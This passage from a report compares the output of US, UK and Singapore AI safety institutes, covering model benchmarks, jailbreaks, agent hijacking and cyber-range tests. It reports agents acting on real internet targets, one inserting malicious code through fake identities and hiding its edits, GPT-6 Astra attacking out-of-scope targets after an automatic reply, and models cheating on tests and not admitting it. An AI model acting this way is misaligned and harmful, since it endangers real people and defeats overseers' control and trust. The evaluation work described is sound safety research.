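| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, the three DeepSeek models | 8 capability benchmarks and a censorship test | Not given in months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks, hijacking and safeguard tests | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
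| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | 23 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and leading US models | One exploit benchmark and one cyber range | Not given in months |

### From "American AI dominates" to eight months

In the 2025 tests, CAISI found that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar work.

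The security results were worse for DeepSeek. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. When the centre used a common jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

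The centre ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the figures describe the risk to a business that hosts the model itself. DeepSeek's own service may behave differently. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". After hearing this from a minister, foreign readers could reasonably wonder whether the centre would have published the opposite result.

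The report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was more mixed. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of cyber challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In mathematics, Kimi beat Opus 4 on both tests and GPT-5 on one. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That seems ungenerous, since Kimi scored 50.5% on the other cyber benchmark and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%.

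A month earlier, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had placed Kimi K2 Thinking second in the world, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). The centre's scores for the model fit that ranking quite well in science and knowledge, but not in cyber.

By the time it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the centre was measuring the gap in months. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

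To combine different tests into one score, the centre treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The centre finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

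The gap varies a great deal between tests, as a selection of them shows.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
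| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

Outsiders would struggle to confirm the three largest gaps. The centre built PortBench and keeps it private, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 set private too. The cyber benchmark is public, but the centre estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. Keeping tasks private does stop developers from training on them. The centre also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

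The centre's token budgets were fairly low. It allowed one million "weighted" tokens per task on PortBench and the cyber benchmark, counting each output token in full, each input token at 2%, and each new input token at a further 23%. If 95% of an agent's tokens are input and a tenth of that input is new, the limit is equivalent to about 11 million ordinary tokens. The UK institute found that newer models gain most from extra tokens on cyber tasks, so a higher limit might have widened the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

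The centre did publish one result that was awkward for American companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for a cost comparison. This reversed the centre's main finding on cost from the previous September. The result is some evidence that the centre's staff report what they measure, even when political leaders might prefer a different result.

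### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, a model from a company founded in Beijing, is closest to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in cyber. The cyber lag of about four months is at the lower end of the UK institute's range of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, so the two bodies roughly agree.

Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the centre's tests, the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 61% for Opus 4.8. To be fair to the model, the centre used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, as scores were 5–10% lower without it. The centre also reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks to check that it was running the model properly.

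The report is most useful on cyber attacks, hijacking and safeguards, where Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when the centre gave it ten tasks that involved developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that the centre tried succeeded. Anyone who hosts the model can remove its safeguards, so these results show only how hard it is to misuse the model through prompts.

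Some outsiders rated GLM-5.2 more highly. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used Artificial Analysis's figures to argue that developers could get similar coding ability to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry suggested the model was competitive at finding vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. These were not replies to the centre, and the security companies tested narrower skills. A business that wants help finding bugs may reasonably care more about their results than about an average over nine benchmarks.

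The last of the five reports, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers fewer tests because of how Moonshot AI was hosting the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

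On The Last Ones, the UK institute's 32-step cyber range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American model did so in seven of ten. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The range has no active defenders, so these results do not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

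These reports also include independent figures on American models, which the centre otherwise rarely publishes. The report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%. Because the scores come from one method, readers can use them for a partial comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on this worrying skill.

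### Flaws that the developers fixed

The best evidence that the centre can find something a developer has missed is its work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, when it found two flaws. According to OpenAI, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The centre's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws.

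OpenAI credited the team's combined expertise in cybersecurity and machine learning. A specialist in only one of these fields might well have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI could easily have afforded to look for the same flaws, so the finding shows that a rich developer will not always have run every test that a small public body can think of.

The centre's part in the work with Anthropic is harder to isolate. Government testers examined several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from misuse and found a range of ways past them. Anthropic repaired specific weaknesses and changed the underlying design to deal with a whole class of attacks. Anthropic did not say which government found which weaknesses, and CAISI (2025) described the research as a partnership with the UK institute and added no findings of its own. The centre therefore deserves some of the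 credit, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

The centre has also learned from other people's attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the centre helped design the analysis and will receive data on the attacks. In the analysis, attacks that worked on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the reverse. A small evaluator could therefore save money by developing attacks on the most robust model and then trying them on the rest.

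### Help from other agencies

The centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts from several agencies who focus on AI and national security. They can take part in the centre's evaluations and regularly give feedback. This helps a team of perhaps 30, which could not hire a specialist in every kind of weapon or easily keep each one busy. But the experts work for other agencies, so they may be unavailable in the one week when a developer offers access to a new model. NIST has not said which evaluations they joined or what they found.

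The centre needs such help with nuclear weapons, for example, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and held by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories it oversees. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the company's work with the NNSA on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse, which Anthropic has since deployed on conversations with Claude. A developer can therefore go straight to the agency with the expertise, in which case the centre is useful only if it adds something, such as a comparison of several companies' models.

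Other agencies may also take over some of the centre's work. The executive order of 2 June requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre and the NSA work together. That would make sense, since the NSA has far more experience of cyber operations and the centre already has agreements with the developers.

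The centre's other products in 2026 are mostly agreements and guidance. In March it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, and with the General Services Administration on evaluating systems the government buys (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). It has also started an initiative on standards for AI agents. These projects may make later evaluations cheaper or better, but it is too early to count them as results.

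NIST's evaluation platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, may not belong on the list, because it is unclear whether the centre runs it. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that it would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, and attributed it to NIST. Other NIST laboratories also test AI, and one has long run a similarly named programme for face recognition. Until NIST clarifies who is responsible, the platform is weak evidence of what the centre can do with its own budget.

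### Why only Britain gets the credit

Developers publish reports with major models to describe how they tested them. In July 2026, Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This counts seriously against the centre, because it had agreements with both companies and had helped both only a year earlier.

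Classification may explain why results about dangerous capabilities are missing, since a finding about nuclear or biological weapons could be too sensitive to mention. It explains less well why vulnerabilities in a commercial product are missing. OpenAI publicly described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after fixing them, and it could have done the same in 2026.

The government or the developers may also have withheld results that were not classified. After the June order to stop publishing, a developer would have reason to ask before including the centre's findings in its own report. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names the centre among the organisations that have tested its models but gives no findings. The centre may therefore have done work that the model reports left out.

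Or the centre may have found little, which would not be very surprising given its size. Suppose the UK institute has three times as many testers, and each tester in either body is equally likely to make the next discovery. The chance that the UK institute makes all n discoveries is then 0.75ⁿ, or about 32% for four discoveries and 6% for ten. The two bodies may also have divided the work, as they did with OpenAI in 2025, when the British team focused on biological safeguards and the American team on the security of agents.

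The missing credits are therefore reasonable evidence that the centre did less than the UK institute to make these models safer, but much weaker evidence that it did nothing. NIST could settle part of the question without revealing secrets by publishing how many flaws the centre reported to each developer and how many the developer fixed.

### How useful the work has been

The centre's published work is good at revealing what developers did not know or would not publish. OpenAI did not know about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about six months closer to the frontier than the centre's did, and Z.ai had published nothing about GLM-5.2's safeguards. None of this required a budget close to a developer's, because the Chinese models were free to download and the work on ChatGPT Agent depended mainly on a few skilled people.

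The findings are reliable enough for some decisions but not others. OpenAI's engineers needed only a working attack to know what to repair, but an official deciding on export controls needs to know how reliable the eight-month figure is. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or about 58 a month, so the centre's 28-point margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro equals only about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks, however, changes the figure by about six months, judging by DeepSeek's rival estimate. The official should therefore treat eight months as an estimate for the centre's mix of tasks, and look at the cyber scores separately if cyber attacks are the concern.

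The centre also now publishes its reports much sooner after a model's release. DeepSeek R1 had been available for about eight months when the centre published its first evaluation. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after the model's release. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published it nine days later. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release and four days before the deadline Moonshot AI had set for publishing the weights, so defenders had a little time to prepare before attackers could download the weights.

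An unknown share of the 40 evaluations covered American models, and those evaluations have no comparable public record. Officials may have received excellent reports on these models in time to act, but only people inside the government and the companies can judge whether they did.

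## What the UK institute has produced with a larger budget

By December 2025, the UK institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to AISI. Five months later, the US centre reported more than 40 evaluations, on about an eighth of the regular annual funding. These counts don't show which body is more productive, because one system may need several evaluations. The two differ more clearly in what outsiders can read. The UK institute publishes results on named American models, usually with the number of attempts and the test conditions, so anyone can judge what the money has bought.

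The AI Security Institute gives some of that money to other researchers, so its testing budget is smaller than its total budget. It has more than £15 million for grants. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects of a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Partners also contribute to the fund.

### Cyber ranges that models solved too soon

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, where the target is an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence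 about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Anthropic later gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. As calculated earlier, chance alone could easily explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the first successes on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that a model can change noticeably without a new release, so a test of an early version may not describe the one customers get.

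OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to the same post. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported two of ten, and AISI's later post does not explain the difference.

No one was defending either range, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to. By July the best American model was finishing The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, and that range was becoming too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

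Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder cyber range that the institute spent five months building. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine to detect attacks. The designers did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. A model starts with a computer on the network but no login details, and has to gain administrative control of the research section.

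AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

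The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test had faults that made it easier. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and no security team was watching the network. The NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

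These faults weaken the claim that Astra can defeat a hardened network more than they weaken the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, more tokens or human help could improve them.

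The tests were cheap to run, with the 23 successful runs costing roughly $6,700 at the median prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens at about $2.30 per million, so 100 million tokens would cost about $230. That is between the optimistic and cautious prices assumed earlier for planning the US centre's cyber tests.

Building the range cost far more than the successful runs. The size of the team is not public, but five people on $250,000 a year each, working full time for five months, would have cost about $520,000, nearly 80 times as much as those runs. A body with $10 million a year could afford one such range but would struggle to replace it as soon as a model solved it. The UK institute can pay for a series of them, but its newest range did not stay ahead of the models for even one round of testing.

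### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026 the institute compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

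In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute found no evidence of real harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

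Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are not reliable rates for each model, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Sol's actions included reusing another agent's access tokens, according to CyberScoop.

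The institute's own errors contributed to the agents' behavior. Some agents had faulty instructions that led them to believe the task had no permitted solution. The instructions listed systems that were off limits, as OpenAI noted in its account, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so these errors cannot be the whole explanation.

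The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that the agents ran without any network sandboxing, which would have limited what they could reach online. Since the attack filters were also off, he was not at all surprised that the agents went after real targets. His criticism is fair, because the institute used finer network controls in its other evaluations and in March had published a test of whether agents can escape from a sandbox. For the July runs it isolated the agents from its own systems but left them open internet access, which by its own account it had failed to reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for watching these runs live.

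The larger budget did not prevent a basic mistake, but it probably helped the institute recover. Staff ended the runs within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began, and the findings were public by 4 August. By then the institute had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations for about two months while several teams tightened internet controls and built live monitoring with help from the NCSC. A small centre could not have spared that many teams. AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most testing could resume.

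### Astra's attacks in a simulation

In a later simulation, the institute again tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

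Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets when the institute's instructions stated more clearly that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

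The institute's results put Astra and Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI's. In the report it published with Astra, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

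Both sets of results could be right, because a model can stay within limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. The institute's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so if two models were equally likely to attempt an attack, the more skilled one would score higher. Skill can't explain the whole difference, because if OpenAI's 0% applied to every setting, Astra should have completed no out-of-scope attacks.

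The test's main weakness is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. If so, it might have attacked more freely than it would outside, because nobody in the simulation was real, or behaved better because it was being tested. After reading the transcripts and considering the earlier incidents, the institute judged that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Misconduct of this kind also affects ordinary capability scores, because an evaluator that does not monitor the runs may count a shortcut as a skill. In July the institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it in cyber tests. It defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that was out of scope or against the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of tests. Asking the model afterwards is a poor check, because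 the institute found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

### Six hours to break a safeguard

The institute measures a model's safeguards partly by how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on harmful requests in general. Between two generations of models, that time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers eventually found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, and protection varied a good deal between companies.

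The institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests to agents carrying out several steps, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

Hours of effort are an imperfect measure because they depend on the tester as well as the model. A team that has broken several generations of safeguards will probably work faster on the next, so the time could stay the same even if the defences had improved. Automation makes the measure even harder to interpret. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, human time may no longer be the main resource an attack requires.

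This work does not need a large budget. At $150 an hour, six hours of a specialist's time costs $900. Even if the institute spent fifty times that on failed attempts and preparation, the total would be $45,000, which the US centre could easily afford. The larger budget helps more to keep a skilled team together across model generations, which makes a 40-fold comparison possible.

### Persuasion and the narrower remit

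Studies with human participants cost more, and the institute has run several on how AI influences people. In September 2025 AISI published a large study of how people use AI to find political information, and in December it published large experiments in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. A company selling a chatbot has little reason to advertise how persuasive its product is, so a public body is well placed to publish this research.

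This research also complicates the criticism that the institute's remit has become too narrow. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which leaves out harms that people already experience. If an AI system wrongly flagged benefit claimants from one ethnic group as likely fraudsters, the institute's skills in testing and statistics would help prove it, but the work would fall outside its focus.

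The institute's posts from then until late October 2026 cover more subjects than the word "security" suggests, including flattery by chatbots, productivity at work, and whether AI systems say they are AI when asked. But no title in the list concerns discrimination, so the narrowing seems real on that subject. One reasonable defence is that academics and ordinary regulators can study bias in products already on sale, while very few bodies can test an unreleased model for its ability to attack a network. Specialising has also worked well for METR and Apollo Research.

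A less obvious drawback is that many of the detailed results published in 2026 concern cyber attacks. The institute also publishes on biology. In October it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models is an effective safeguard, though further training may undo it. It has probably kept its most sensitive results on weapons secret, for good reason. Even so, the public knows most about cyber attacks, the risk that a computer can score most easily.

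### Two years of trends, and software for everyone

The Frontier AI Trends Report, which the institute first published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. They completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. To make these comparisons, the institute had to run new models on similar tasks for years, which is easier with a budget planned several years ahead.

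The December report also estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. In February 2026 the institute revised its internal estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

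The estimate is less certain than its decimal place suggests. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. To check whether any one model was responsible for the trend, it left out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software engineering imply 4.2 months, and this agreement across different tasks is better evidence than either organisation's calculations alone.

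Other conclusions in the Trends Report were also soon out of date. The report found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy but no spontaneous harmful behaviour in any model, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, the institute's own agents invented people on the live internet.

Inspect may prove to be the institute's longest-lasting product. This free software handles the parts that evaluations have in common, such as giving a model tools, managing a long exchange with it and having another model grade its answers, so evaluators can concentrate on writing the tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools.

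The institute released Inspect in spring 2024, when its technical team was just passing 30 researchers. That is about the size of the US centre in 2026, so a small team can evidently build a tool of this kind. Since then, a larger team has added a library of ready-made tests, tools for isolating agents safely and software for reading their transcripts. It has also released optstop, which keeps repeating a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough. This would most benefit a small evaluator with little to spend on computing.

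### What the developers already knew

Comparing the institute's findings with the companies' own statements gives a mixed picture of how much was new to the developers.

| Subject | What the developer had reported | What the institute contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber skills of Mythos Preview | A major advance | Confirmed it, and found GPT-5.5 at a similar level |
| Safeguards of GPT-5.5 | Protections against malicious cyber requests | Found a jailbreak in six hours, which led to updates |
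| Cyber skills of GPT-6 Astra | Reached OpenAI's "Critical" level | Confirmed them on a whole network, with times and costs |
| Conduct of GPT-6 Astra | Stayed within scope better than Sol | Found a test where it did much worse than Sol |
| Conduct of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic | Most worrying behaviour appeared in internal use | Had no published test of this kind of use |

The institute's confirmation of Mythos Preview's abilities was useful because people had good reason to doubt Anthropic. The company had called the model dangerous enough to justify an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, and sceptics suspected exaggeration, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains. The institute's results partly supported each side. Mythos Preview succeeded more than 85% of the time on apprentice-level tasks, but several rival models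 did about as well, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on the long attack.

That lead was short. On the institute's expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, well above GPT-5.4 at 52.4%. Neither company had much reason to publicise this, because it meant that a rival had matched Anthropic's model and that OpenAI's product was close to a model Anthropic considered dangerous. The institute's results showed that the danger was not confined to one company.

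OpenAI already knew that Astra was very capable at hacking. In September, after the model had built working attacks on a browser and a hardened operating system, OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that it met the company's Critical threshold. Irregular, a private tester, also found a sharp improvement, although *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the firm's hardest challenges. Zero Energy added a realistic company network and a price that a business can compare with its spending on defence. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI replied that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and that the public version has stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about the product, but in making it OpenAI did not dispute the model's underlying ability.

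OpenAI also knew about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks before the institute published its post. OpenAI's report on the model described independent evaluations with similar findings, but according to Socket, the launch announcement left them out. The institute's post made the result far more prominent than it had been in a technical document that few customers would read.

The clearest gap in the institute's work is how models behave inside the companies that make them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only when its own staff used it under monitoring. Anthropic's 24-hour review before wider internal use had missed this behaviour, so an outside tester with a short period of access would probably have missed it too.

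Developers have an advantage because they hold far more records of their models at work. When Anthropic searched for incidents like those in its July cyber tests, Claude reviewed all 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. That is 230 times the 40,000 or so transcripts the UK institute scanned after its own incident. If a model did something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, 9.2 million transcripts would contain about 92 examples, while 40,000 would have only a 33% chance of containing any. An outside evaluator therefore needs the developer's records to study behaviour that rare, however well the government funds its tests.

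## Singapore and the sharing of tests between small institutes

Singapore's institute mostly does work that doesn't require a developer's records or an unreleased model. With funding that averages at most S$10 million a year, it tests how AI systems behave in everyday jobs and in languages other than English. It has also helped lead all three joint exercises that the international network of institutes has published, so its record is a good case for judging whether small bodies can achieve more by sharing their work.

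### Why Singapore tests everyday uses

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industry, made the Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute in May 2024, according to *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) from Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the centre. The institute can therefore draw on academic researchers and an agency that deals with businesses every day.

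Many of Singapore's testing tools are for those businesses. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for testing how well AI is governed. Moonshot, an open-source toolkit, tests language models. In October 2026 IMDA launched a starter kit that helps companies check what an agent did, what information it used and whether it stayed within its permissions. The institute and more than 20 companies and testers advised on the kit, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

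IMDA also encourages private testing. It helped launch a pilot that brings testing firms together with companies already using generative AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA has since announced a scheme to accredit testing firms. Singapore's output looks large beside the institute's budget partly because IMDA and private companies do much of the work.

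The choice of everyday uses fits national policy. In September 2026 a minister, Tan Kiat How, said Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value instead of trying to accumulate AI capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). An agent that emails a customer's bank details to the wrong person is a pressing problem for a country with that aim.

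Tests of this kind are cheap because they can use public datasets and available models, and don't require classified knowledge or a laboratory. In the network's July 2025 exercise, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, or 2,808 runs. At the average of $1.84 per run that Kapoor and colleagues paid, the computing would cost about $5,200. If a native speaker took 15 minutes to check each run at $50 an hour, checking would add about $35,000. Translating some 2,200 tasks and tools at the same hourly rate, with half an hour for each, would add another $55,000. The times and hourly rate are guesses, but the total of about $95,000 is less than a tenth of the earlier estimate for one laboratory trial with novices.

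Developers have less reason to test languages with few paying customers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, whose study of the network is discussed below, cite research finding that standard safety evaluations rarely check whether models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. One of the two models in the network's February 2025 exercise officially supported only English, although it could respond to users in other languages.

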